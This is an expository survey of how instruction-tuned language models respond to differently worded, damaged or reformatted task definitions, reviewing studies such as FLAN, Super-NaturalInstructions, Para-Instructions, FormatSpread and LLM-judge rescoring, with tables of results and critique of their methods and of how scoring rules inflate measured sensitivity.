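# Robustness to Differently Worded Instructions in Language Models That Must Handle Any New Task

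## Task definitions, instruction tuning and the ways wording varies

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Instruction tuning trains such a model further on many tasks, each described in words, so that it can do new tasks from a description. The text that tells the model what task to perform is the task definition. Two users who want the same task done will usually define it differently, and a model may do it well for one of them and badly for the other. A model is robust to wording if its answers are equally correct under either definition.

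Before instruction tuning, developers mostly trained a model for one task at a time, using labelled examples (inputs paired with correct outputs). According to Google's *Introducing FLAN* (2021), this method requires many examples, and the developer has to store a separate set of model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for every task. *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) adds that collecting the examples can be infeasible when a system has to handle a new task immediately.

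### How a definition takes the place of labelled examples

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, built FLAN, one of the early instruction-tuned models, from 62 existing datasets. They wrote plain-language instructions around the items in each dataset, grouped the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, and trained a model with 137 billion parameters on every cluster except the one they meant to test. A model tested on translation, for example, had seen no translation tasks during tuning. To find out whether the instructions mattered, they repeated the training with only inputs and outputs. The average score on four unseen types of task fell from 55.2 with instructions to 37.3 without them. Putting only the name of the task and dataset before each training input gave 46.6. The sentences describing the tasks therefore contributed part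 of the gain, beyond what the model learned from practice on many tasks.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, write the setup as M(I, x) = y, where the model M receives an instruction I and an input x and should return the output y. Under the older method, the weights of M encoded the task, so a new task required new weights. Here M stays the same and only I changes from task to task. The model has learned how descriptions relate to outputs from labelled examples of other tasks, but it must learn about the new task from I. A clumsy definition can therefore do more harm than one clumsy example among thousands in training, because it may be the model's only information about the task.

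Super-NaturalInstructions, the collection that Wang and colleagues assembled, is the standard early resource for this kind of training. It holds 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages, from 88 contributors. Every task has a definition, 56.6 words long on average, and a few examples of correct and incorrect outputs with short explanations. Each task also has instances, which are inputs with their acceptable outputs, and the average task has 3,106 of them. Reviewers checked that an average speaker of the language could solve the task from the instructions. A correct example is called a demonstration when it is shown to the model with the definition, to give the model an input and output to imitate.

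Wang and colleagues trained Tk-Instruct, a model with 11 billion parameters, on 757 tasks and tested it on 119 other English tasks. Given a definition and two demonstrations, it scored 62.0 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much an output's wording overlaps with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Its counterpart without instruction tuning scored 30.2, and a model trained on 1,000 labelled examples from each test task scored 74.3. Instruction tuning closed about 72% of the gap between those two models, using only the two labelled examples in the prompt from each test task. Demonstrations improved the scores of smaller models too. A 3-billion-parameter version trained and tested with only definitions scored 45.0, while one that also had two demonstrations scored 54.3.

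The collection has one definition per task, so a model trained on it gets no practice at recognising the same task when it is worded differently. Developers still train on it. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) drew 55,793 of their 122,806 training samples from it. They note that builders of newer instruction datasets often use language models to paraphrase the instructions, which adds variety but keeps the wording clean and well edited.

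### One task, several definitions

Gu and colleagues use a grammar-correction task from the collection as an example. Its definition begins "In this task, you will be shown an incorrect English sentence" and then says "You need to generate a corrected form of the input sentence." One demonstration corrects "The car's wheel are loose" to "The car's wheel is loose". One instance is a long sentence about the doctor a man sees "when he has a flue". The reference answer changes "flue" to "flu" and adds two commas.

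Gu and colleagues hired three graduate students in language processing to reword the task definitions. Each student saw the task's name, its original definition and ten labelled instances, and wrote a new definition. Two checkers returned it for changes until they found it valid and different enough from the original. One student began with "You are given an English sentence that has some small grammatical errors" and told the model to "fix all the errors inside". Another told the model to correct the sentence and "write out his correct form", which contains the sort of slip that real users make.

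A paraphrase is a rewording that leaves the requested task unchanged, and the checkers accepted both of these as valid definitions of the same task. The sentence about the doctor shows that this judgment depends on a sensible reading. "Flue" for "flu" is a spelling mistake, and the student who wrote of "small grammatical errors" did not mention spelling. Someone who followed that definition literally could leave the word uncorrected and lose marks. Hardly anyone would read it that way, but whether two definitions describe the same task depends on what reasonable readers take them to mean, and they sometimes disagree.

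### The kinds of variation

The table sorts the main kinds of variation, with an invented example of each for the grammar task.

| Kind of variation | Example | Does the task stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Different authors | "Rewrite this sentence without its mistakes" | Yes, if both authors want the same output |
| Length and conciseness | "Correct this:" in place of a paragraph | Yes, unless the missing words held a requirement |
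| Layout | A blank line or a label before the sentence | Yes |
| Typing errors | "Corect the sentense" | Yes, while a reader can recover the words |
| Dialect and register | "Sort the grammar out in this, would you" | Yes |
| Slight change of task | "Correct the spelling only" | No |
| Deliberate manipulation | Hidden text that asks for something else | Sometimes; the purpose defines this kind, not the form |

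Changes to layout are the clearest example of edits that should not affect a model's output but can. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a doubled space or a capital letter changes the tokens but not the meaning. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, catalogues 68 edits in 11 families for a testing tool of the same name, and used a language model to check whether each edited text kept its meaning. Changes to formatting, to surface conventions such as date style, and to the spaces or quotation marks around a text passed every time. Word-level noise, which includes typos, dropped words and synonyms, passed 74% of the time.

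Across all the edits that Tran classes as natural and meaning-preserving, the average was only 67%, against 15% for a control group of edits that change the content. Some of the shortfall comes from the test, since one family had almost no suitable inputs. Some of it is probably real, because putting a persona in front of a request arguably changes the request. The judging model may also have been too lenient in places. It passed a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", though Tran prints only the beginning, and the rest may restore the question.

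Instructions written by different people can differ in much more than layout. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) points out that two prompts can convey the same message while sharing no words and differing greatly in length. Classifying such differences does not show which ones matter. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses six dimensions, including role framing, length and choice of verb, to describe rewordings of the instructions given to models that grade answers. Grouping the prompts by any of these dimensions explained agreement between different models' grades no better than grouping them at random, although with five paraphrases per group, the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect.

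Instruction length varies widely even among researchers. The average definition in Super-NaturalInstructions is 56.6 words long, compared with 24.8 in PromptSource, another public collection, and 8.2 in FLAN. Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to the intended reader, since people write short prompts for models and long guidelines for human annotators. A shorter instruction defines the same task only if it keeps every requirement of the longer one. For example, "Correct this" leaves it unclear whether to return the whole sentence or just the repaired word.

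*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) distinguishes keyboard slips, such as swapped or missing letters, from errors in spacing, capitals and punctuation, and treats paraphrase as a further type of variation. Dialect has had less direct study. The closest example in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) is a set of queries that a language model rewrote to sound "very informal", with slang and idioms. This is a weak substitute for dialect, which has its own regular grammar and which its speakers do not use to sound casual. Much of the variation in this research is also model-written. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), for example, uses a Gemini model to simulate how different users would express the same intent. Gu and colleagues instead collected a small number of definitions written by three people.

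Changing a single word in an instruction can turn a paraphrase into a new task. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) studies requests for product recommendations, such as for CRM software, which companies use to keep track of customers. Changing "best CRM" to "top CRM" keeps the intent the same, but changing "CRM" to "AI CRM" asks about different products. Random noise can also change the task. When Alajrami and colleagues automatically replaced words in an instruction to rewrite a paragraph in a "shorter, easier to understand form", "shorter" became "new", so a model that then returns a long paragraph has made no mistake. They acknowledge that their replacements may alter the core meaning, so a drop in score after such edits can reflect changes in the task as well as failures of the model.

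Deliberate manipulation fits the scheme least well, because the same text can be written with honest or hostile intent. Tran counts look-alike characters, such as a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one, as natural variation because the text reads the same and carries no added instruction, even though spoofers use the same trick. Edits that hide an instruction in invisible characters fall outside that class. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial edits as worst cases that seldom occur in practice and usually require access to a model's internal weights. That description does not fit prompt injection, in which someone with no authority over the model plants instructions in material the model processes. A manipulator can also use an ordinary paraphrase if the model happens to fail on it.

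### Several wordings per dataset in FLAN and T0

Developers saw early that a model might overfit to one phrasing, so Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates (fixed wordings and layouts into which each input goes) for each dataset and picked one at random for every training example. Up to three of the ten "turned the task around", for example by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a review was favourable. When they compared training on one, four and ten templates per dataset, the number had little effect on scores for unseen tasks, and none once the training included four datasets per cluster, a result they called "striking". But the comparison measured average performance, which can stay level while the gap between good and bad wordings changes.

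In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), Sanh, Webson and colleagues measured how much their model's scores varied between prompts. They wanted the model, T0, to be "more robust to the wording choices of the prompts". They encouraged 36 contributors to write prompts in varied styles, and drew T0's training prompts from the resulting pool of 2,073, which covered 177 datasets. Going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of 11 unseen datasets and narrowed the spread between prompts on 7. The 7 of 11 is weak evidence of narrowing, since a result at least that high would occur about 27% of the time if the spread were equally likely to narrow or widen. Adding prompts that changed the original task narrowed the spread further on 8 of the 11. Adding more datasets raised the medians but did not consistently narrow the spread.

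A narrow spread of scores across prompts is also not enough by itself. Sanh and colleagues tried ten prompts on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model without instruction tuning, for a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Nine of the ten gave results close to guessing. The median accuracy was 52.96%, and the middle half of the scores lay within 1.28 percentage points. The model was stable because it failed under nearly every wording. Users need correct answers, and those answers should stay the same only when a change in wording doesn't change the task. Are instruction-tuned models reliable in this sense, and which kinds of variation should a system meant for any new task have to tolerate?

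## The view that a general system should handle any wording

The most demanding view is that a general system should tolerate any variation in how instructions are worded. Gu and colleagues write that a robust system should "handle any new tasks regardless of the variability of instructions".

In the notation of Super-NaturalInstructions, where a model M receives an instruction I and an input x, the demand fits on one line. Let P(I) be the set of all paraphrases of I, and let c(y) be the correctness of an answer y to the input x, on whatever scale suits the task. The demand is then:

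c(M(I′, x)) = c(M(I, x)) for every I′ in P(I) and every input x

This property is called invariance. The equation compares the correctness of the outputs rather than their text, since two summaries of an article can be equally good while sharing few words. Many models also choose their words partly at random, so for them c must be averaged over repeated runs. Otherwise a tester would mistake random variation for an effect of wording.

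A model that always fails also satisfies the equation, so anyone who makes the demand also wants high correctness. Requiring the equation to hold for every input is much stricter than comparing average scores. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right under each of two differently worded definitions. Those may be the same 80 questions, but the overlap could be as small as 60. The model would then get 20 questions right only under the first wording and another 20 only under the second, even though the averages are identical.

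### Why ask for so much

Users see an empty text box and cannot know which wordings a developer used in training. Puri, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *How Many Data Samples is an Additional Instruction Worth?*, describe instructions as a way for non-experts to define a task without building a dataset or a model, and add that such users can write them in many different ways. If only some wordings work, the reliable way to find out which is to test several on inputs with known answers. Users then have to collect the labelled examples that instruction tuning was supposed to make unnecessary.

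A developer could instead publish recommended wordings, which is reasonable for a product with a fixed list of tasks. Recommended wordings do not help with a system meant for any new task, because nobody will have tested wordings for that task in advance.

Published scores can also mislead users about what they will get. In tests of OpenAI models, *State of What Art?* (2024) reports that a benchmark's original instruction beat the estimated average of its paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. For the davinci model, accuracy was 21 points higher on average with the original instructions. These are old models, and automatic paraphrases may be clumsier than what a person would write. But a score that depends on the benchmark's own wording is a less reliable guide for users who word the task differently.

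The other argument is that a system that needs the right phrase has not learned the task. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) reports an extreme example from a model that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. The model succeeded in 100% of trials when told to "fire up the stove" but in only 6% when told to "turn on the stove", with 50 trials for each phrase. The pair comes from a search for phrases that differ by one edit and give different results, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. But the phrase that failed is the one most people would try first, and few of those who saw it fail would think of trying "fire up".

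This model has learned the task in the sense that it has learned the movements and can work the stove every time. But instruction tuning is supposed to teach a model how descriptions relate to tasks, and this model has not learned that relation for the most ordinary description of the task. We would not say that a human assistant understood a request if they could carry it out only when it was worded in one particular way.

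*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues that we should expect language models to be sensitive to how an idea is worded, because developers train them explicitly on language and not on ideas. This prediction about default behavior doesn't make it unreasonable to demand that a general system handle any wording, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a model does.

### Damaged definitions

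Gu and colleagues tested whether T5, a Google language model, could meet this demand. They used versions with 3 and 11 billion parameters that they had trained on the tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions. Both are tiny by current standards, and their scores are outdated. The design of the tests still matters because the paper's conclusions go further than the tests can support.

They began by damaging the definitions of 119 English test tasks. In some versions they deleted common function words such as "the"; deleted, inserted or replaced five to ten words; or shuffled all the words. In others they repeated a sentence, changed the order of the sentences, or replaced the whole definition with that of another task picked at random. They tested each version alone and with two demonstrations, which always belonged to the correct task. In six of the twelve task categories, an answer is correct only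 if it matches the reference exactly. The table gives the 3-billion-parameter model's scores in those six.

| Category | Correct definition alone | Shuffled definition alone | Correct definition with demonstrations | Wrong definition with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability | 49.8 | 20.1 | 63.6 | 53.3 |
| Cause and effect | 50.0 | 4.2 | 48.2 | 45.9 |
| Coreference | 36.1 | 18.1 | 48.1 | 41.1 |
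| Dialogue acts | 43.2 | 7.8 | 57.0 | 33.8 |
| Word analogy | 19.7 | 14.2 | 51.8 | 38.2 |
| Textual entailment | 40.1 | 8.6 | 46.6 | 28.3 |

When the model had only the definition, shuffling the words lowered its scores sharply. In answerability classification, which asks whether a question has an answer in the material supplied, the score fell from 49.8 to 20.1. The unweighted average across the six categories fell from 39.8 to 12.2. This is weak evidence against invariance, though, because a person might well fail to follow a shuffled definition too. The paper's sample includes the run "You generate English incorrect be need task". P(I) contains only paraphrases, and it is hard to argue that a scrambled text still requests anything definite.

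Repeating or reordering sentences usually leaves the task unchanged, and the average fell by less than two points under these edits, even without demonstrations. Deleting function words is an in-between case. People can generally read the resulting text, but the average dropped by about eight points and word analogies fell from 19.7 to 7.6. Gu and colleagues describe the effect of word-level damage as slight. That holds for most of their edits, but deleting function words and shuffling are clear exceptions.

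With two demonstrations the model was much steadier. Shuffling the words lowered the score by only 3.5 points on average, and even substituting the definition of a completely different task lowered it by just 12.5. Gu and colleagues conclude that correct examples with an incorrect instruction are better than a correct instruction without examples. Their results support this in only three of the six exact-match categories: answerability, coreference and word analogy. The correct definition alone scored more than nine points higher in dialogue acts and almost twelve points higher in textual entailment. Averaged over the six categories, the two conditions tie at about 40, but only because of the large gap in word analogy. Of the six categories scored with ROUGE-L, four support the claim.

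For the model Gu and colleagues tested, two worked examples with the wrong definition were about as useful as the right definition with no examples. They acknowledge that the model may have learned the pattern of the examples in some tasks. A model that copes with a damaged definition by imitating the examples has not shown that it can handle different wordings, so "robust" in these results may not mean robust to rewording. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, likewise attribute much of the gain from instruction tuning to superficial patterns such as the output format.

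The larger model was no steadier. With demonstrations, the 11-billion-parameter version lost an average of 10.8 points on the exact-match categories when Gu and colleagues shuffled the definition, about three times the smaller model's loss. Its score on dialogue acts fell from 63.1 to 39.9. They call such drops occasional, but the average suggests that the problem is more general. Swapping in a wrong definition also lowered the larger model's score more, by 15.3 points compared with 12.5 for the smaller model, so it may have relied more on the definition, which would itself be an improvement. Gu and colleagues give no results for the larger model with damaged definitions and no demonstrations.

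### Four definitions for each of 23 tasks

The second test comes much closer to the demand that a general system handle any wording. Gu and colleagues built Para-Instructions for this test, using definitions that three graduate students reworded by hand. They drew two tasks from each of the twelve categories, except grammar correction, which had only one. Each of the 23 tasks has four valid definitions, the original and three new ones.

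Para-Instructions is presented as the first dataset with several human-oriented definitions per task, but Puri and colleagues had released one about nine months earlier. Their dataset covers 426 tasks from the same parent collection, with an average of 4.59 variants each. The students who wrote those variants could use automatic rewriting tools, and the dataset was meant mainly to test whether extra definitions improve training. Para-Instructions is far smaller but has the advantage that people wrote and checked every new definition.

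Across twelve categories and two model sizes, the average score with the new definitions was within 2.2 points of the original in 21 of 24 comparisons. In the other three, the smaller model lost 5.4 points on dialogue acts and gained 7.9 on textual entailment, and the larger model lost 5.3 on coreference. Gu and colleagues call the system "considerably robust" on this basis, and add that performance generally stays stable under paraphrase "once demonstrations are available".

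Gu and colleagues ran this test only with demonstrations, which seriously limits it. The first test had already shown that the definition contributes little when demonstrations are present. In answerability classification, replacing the definition with that of an unrelated task lowered the smaller model's score by about ten points. An honest rewording could hardly lower it more, so the test had little room to detect a failure. For the demand that a system handle any wording, the most important case is a user who writes a definition and supplies no examples. Para-Instructions would have suited that case well, but Gu and colleagues did not test it.

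The new definitions may also be closer to the originals than a user's wording would be, because each student saw the original before writing, whereas a user has none to follow. One of the grammar definitions, which ends "You must create the input sentence in its corrected form", follows the original almost phrase by phrase.

Three wordings are also a very small sample when the demand covers every paraphrase. Suppose a share p of all the wordings people might use for a task would make the model fail. The chance that three random wordings all work is (1 − p)³, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 63%. A tester who sees no failure in three wordings of one task therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95% level, that more than half of all wordings fail. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 wordings without a failure. Testing 23 tasks helps support a claim about the average task,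 but helps less with a claim about any particular one.

### Short prompts without demonstrations

In the third test, Gu and colleagues ran the same models on DiversePrompt, a dataset of 24 tasks with an average of 7.75 prompts each. The prompts are short, averaging 10.75 words, and include no demonstrations. The models did badly, with the larger one scoring 11.4 on adding numbers, 46.0 on giving a word's first letter and zero on writing numbers out in words. Gu and colleagues interpret these results as a sign that the models are fragile with unfamiliar tasks and formats.

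However, they changed the tasks, the length of the wording and the presence of demonstrations all at once. A model of this size and age might fail at addition regardless of how the request was worded. They acknowledge that the tasks are very different, but reply that the models also fell short on kinds of task that both datasets contain. One of their comparisons is between a score of about 24.6 on text generation and scores of 8 to 13 on translation, but those are different tasks, and their reference answers may not be equally easy to match.

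Their scores for individual prompts are better evidence, because the task stays fixed. One task asks which of two sentences describes the cause. With the larger model, "Which of the two events is the cause?" scored 16.3 on ROUGE-L, while "The input is a cause and effect, write the cause" scored 44.8. For picking the animals out of a list, "extract animals" scored 12.1 and "Extract all animals from the input list" scored 35.3. The spread was smaller for turning sentences into the passive, from 88.2 to 97.8. These examples come from four tasks that Gu and colleagues examined closely because their scores varied widely, so they are not a representative sample. Some of the gap on the cause task may also come from the scoring, because "the second one" answers the question correctly but shares almost no words with the reference. Even so, this is the most direct evidence in the paper that the model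 fails to meet the demand when it is given only the definition.

Gu and colleagues offer advice on writing better prompts, but their own scores only partly support it. They suggest verbs with a single clear sense, so "write" and "extract" should do better than "output" and "list". Yet "extract animals" came last of nine prompts for its task, and "output the negation of the input" scored 74.1, against 63.3 for a prompt that told the model to "write a sentence" with the opposite meaning. Their other suggestion, to state the action instead of asking a question, fits the results on the cause task, where the two prompts phrased as questions came last.

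Results from Command R+, a later and much larger model with 104 billion parameters, also suggest no simple rule for wording prompts. According to *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, paraphrases that changed the syntax of a prompt raised scores on dialogue generation by 19.4% and lowered them on question answering by 10.7%. All six groups of paraphrase lowered scores on question rewriting. If the same kind of change helps one task and hurts another, advice on phrasing will not carry over to a new task, which strengthens the case for making the system handle any wording.

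### Wordings the model has and has not seen

None of Gu and colleagues' tests separates hard wordings from merely unfamiliar ones. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) studied that difference in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*. They asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write the instructions they would give an instruction-tuned model with no demonstrations. They then compared the resulting 319 instructions, which covered 75 tasks, with instructions of the same general type from the models' training data.

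They tested five models from three families. Flan-T5 is a T5 model trained on a later, larger version of the FLAN collection, Alpaca is a version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions, and T0++ belongs to the T0 family. The first benchmark, MMLU, is a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. The second consists of 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collaborative collection. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, and its last column shows the change on MMLU only.

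| Model | Wordings seen in training | New wordings | Change | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 57.3 | 54.2 | −3.1 | −0.6 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.4 | 59.2 | −2.2 | −0.5 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1 | 38.5 | −5.6 | −2.2 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1 | 43.9 | −5.2 | −0.9 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6 | 49.8 | −2.8 | +0.2 |

Every model did worse with the new wordings, by an average of 3.8 points. Sun and colleagues report larger drops in their text, "over five points" on average and 6.9 points for the larger Flan-T5, whose drop is 2.2 points in their table. Both sets of figures show a decline, but only the smaller ones come with a full breakdown. In the Alpaca models, about two thirds of the drop comes from one type of task, sorting items into more than two categories, where the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 32.1 to 16.4.

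The count of 75 tasks also overstates the variety of new instructions, because Sun and colleagues treated all 57 MMLU subjects as a single question-answering task with one shared pool of new instructions. The seen and new instructions also differed in more than familiarity. The seen ones were generic and fit any task of a given type, whereas most of the new ones outside MMLU were written for a specific task, which could account for some of the drop. On MMLU, where both sets were generic, four of the five models changed by less than a point. Sun and colleagues explain this differently, suggesting that generic new instructions for MMLU were more like the ones the models had seen. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment can't separate them.

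Averages understate the problem for an individual user. On the BIG-bench question-answering tasks, the larger Flan-T5's average accuracy fell only 3.4 points, from 67.9 to 64.6, but the standard deviation across wordings rose from 1.8 to 8.5. A user could, without making any mistake, choose a wording one standard deviation below average and get about 56% accuracy. They would have no way of knowing that a colleague's wording was getting over 70%.

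In a smaller experiment on seven BIG-bench datasets, Sun and colleagues gave the larger Flan-T5 instructions from its training that were written for a completely different task with the same output format. To identify the language of a sentence, for instance, the model might be told to name the category that four words belong to. Oddly, it scored better on average with these wrong but familiar instructions than with correct ones it had not seen before. The inputs themselves may have given the task away, which would make the content of the instruction less important than it seems. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a model that works out what to do from the meaning of the instruction.

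In Sun and colleagues' extended version of the work, *Evaluating the Zero-Shot Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024), the drop is statistically significant for every model except T0++. New wordings also hurt when models had to write text. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the smaller Flan-T5's summaries fell from 41.5 to 32.3 on a measure of overlapping word pairs, though on another news dataset they lost only 0.4. Demonstrations helped, as Gu and colleagues had found, but only slightly, and the results varied more with the choice of demonstrations as their number grew. The later version also repeats the proposed remedy, which trains a few added parameters to make a model's outputs agree across paraphrases.

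They could not include Llama2-Chat, Meta's chat model of the time, because its instruction-tuning data was not available. Without that data, researchers had no way to find out which wordings the model had seen, and users are in the same position with nearly every model they use.

### Which wordings define the same task

One weakness of comparing seen with unseen instructions is that the inputs often change too. *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models* (Ni, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) kept the inputs fixed. It gave six models sentences that mention two entities, such as a person and an organisation, and asked how the two were related. In one form of the task, the model chose among full statements, such as that the person is an employee of the organisation. In the other, it classified the relationship using a list of labels. The models had been trained on the first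 form, question answering, but not on the second, relation extraction. Each form had four phrasings.

Going from the familiar form to the unfamiliar one lowered the score in 18 of 24 comparisons, sometimes by a lot. On one dataset, the larger Flan-T5 fell from 66.8 to 49.8 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false answers. Scores varied much less across the four phrasings within each form, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 3.8 points. Whether this model is badly or only mildly sensitive to wording therefore depends on whether the two forms are the same task. Both require the same fact about the same sentence, which suggests that they are, but they require different outputs and present different choices. Ni and colleagues call one a seen task and the other an unseen task. By that description, the 17-point fall is a failure on a new task and is not evidence about invariance to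 wording.

The main difficulty with the demand is that its equation holds for every I′ in P(I) but does not specify what P(I) contains. "Any wording" has no boundary until someone decides which wordings define the same task.

Researchers mostly decide which wordings are equivalent by writing a rule. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) counts two instructions as equivalent if they have the same intent, constraints and meaning, with no requirement added or removed. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) treats two questions as equivalent if they could replace each other in the same context, carry the same assumptions and admit the same answer. Two GPT models apply this test, and another model must then confirm that each version implies the other. These rules are sensible, but they are stipulations. A stricter rule makes invariance easier to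 achieve because it excludes rewordings that a model might fail on, and a rule that accepted only the original text would make every model invariant.

Even people sometimes disagree about whether two instructions request the same task. For *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three annotators independently judged whether each of 328 instructions requested a task identical to that of its paraphrase. They split on 39 pairs, or about 12%. The researchers could settle most of these by checking which objects the simulated environment contained. They judged 30 equivalent and 8 ambiguous, and counted one, which replaced "fork" with "tine", as a failure. *Rephrase Before You Act* also excluded eight sets of phrases that had produced significant differences, because the phrases were ambiguous in the scene that the robot faced.

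Most written tasks have no definite list of equivalent wordings to check against, and people's judgments of equivalence come in degrees. Annotators for *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* rated whether pairs of reworded grading instructions required the same task, and their average rating was 76 out of 100. The researchers reasonably took this as high equivalence, but the equation needs a yes or a no for each pair. A cut-off at 70 would admit many pairs that a cut-off at 90 would exclude, so the same model could pass under one and fail under the other.

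The grammar task in Para-Instructions is one such case. Gu and colleagues' checkers accepted a definition that mentions only "small grammatical errors". By their judgment, a model that follows this definition literally and leaves "flue" uncorrected has broken invariance. A rule against adding or removing requirements could exclude this definition, which narrows the kind of error to correct. The model's answer would then not count against it, because the model followed the instruction it was given.

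## The view that much of the measured sensitivity comes from the scoring

The equation for invariance compares the correctness of two answers, so its result depends on how the tester scores them. If the scoring marks good answers wrong under some wordings but not others, a consistent model will seem sensitive to wording. Some researchers think this explains much of the sensitivity measured in earlier work, which had led testers to doubt any score from a single prompt.

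### FormatSpread and the 76-point gap

The best-known finding in dispute comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023). In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, they reported accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompt layouts with the same meaning. They kept the task definition and changed only the punctuation, spacing, capitalization and numbering around the material.

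They wrote a small grammar that splits a layout into fields. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Two layouts are equivalent if they have the same descriptors and structure and differ only in separators, spacing, capitalization or numbering. This definition avoids most disputes about which wordings define the same task.

Testing every layout on every item would take too much computation, so the tool, FormatSpread, uses Thompson sampling. In each round, it draws a plausible accuracy for every layout based on the results so far, then tests the layout with the highest draw on another small batch of items. FormatSpread uses half its evaluations to look for the best layout and the other half to look for the worst. The spread is the difference in accuracy between the two.

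Sclar and colleagues tested 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, with one or five demonstrations in each prompt. With ten random layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, so the 76-point gap, from the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, was an extreme case. However, large spreads persisted with bigger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 over 320 layouts. Because the spread is the gap between the best and worst layouts, it tends to grow as testers try more of them.

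In one task, a model had to say which of four kinds of stereotype a passage involved. Accuracy was 4.3% with a colon after "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without the colons. Random guessing would score about 25%, so confusion about the passages is unlikely to explain the 4.3%. The colons more probably pushed the model towards a label that was rarely correct.

Sclar and colleagues mostly scored models by ranking the probabilities of the permitted answers, but they also tried checking whether the output began with the expected answer. Changing one element of a layout, such as a separator, moved accuracy by at least five points in 11% of cases when they ranked probabilities and in 24% when they checked the output.

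### How a correct answer gets marked wrong

In log-likelihood scoring, the tester looks up the probability that the model assigns to each permitted answer as the next piece of text, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, without having the model write a reply. For example, a prompt might ask a multiple-choice question whose answer is B and tell the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that would correctly write "I have chosen option B" might give "I" a probability of 98% as the first piece of text, "A" 0.3% and "B" 0.2%. The tester would then record A and mark the model wrong.

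In rigid answer matching, a program compares the model's written answer with a reference by a fixed rule. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", the answer gets no credit under a rule that requires identical text, and half credit under a rule that measures overlapping words, because one of the two words matches. If one wording of the task leads the model to write numbers as digits and another leads it to spell them out, its score will change even though its answers are equally correct.

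### Twelve templates and an LLM judge

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of the measured sensitivity comes from such errors. They ran four small open models (LLaMA-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral) and three proprietary ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. They scored the answers by conventional rules where these existed, and then with an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another model's answer is correct. They gave the judge, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the reference answer and the model's answer.

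The largest change came on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under log-likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so under at least one template, log-likelihood scoring probably didn't measure what the model knew.

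They also checked whether different templates rank the models in the same order, using a correlation that equals 1 when the order never changes. The table compares the two kinds of scoring on the same models.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Rule-based scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (multiple choice) | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
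| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 1 open, 3 proprietary | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition problems) | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

For the three multiple-choice benchmarks, Hua and colleagues also give higher figures for the judge, such as 0.90 on GPQA, but these include the proprietary models, and a ranking is easier to preserve when some models are clearly stronger than the rest. Among the four open models, the ranking on GPQA still depended considerably on the template.

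The multiple-choice templates show why rule-based scoring did so badly. Five of the twelve require a particular form of reply, such as "The answer is [choice]", and four number the options instead of lettering them. A rule that expects a bare letter can then penalise a model for following the instruction. On MATH, the rule-based scorer checks whether simplified expressions are equivalent, and its results were almost the same as the judge's. The poor results therefore came from crude rules, and a well-designed rule can be as stable as a judge.

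Two older models gave similar results. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the standard deviation across templates fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 when the judge scored the answers instead of the rules, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. This suggests that scoring errors also inflated the sensitivity that researchers measured around the time FormatSpread was published.

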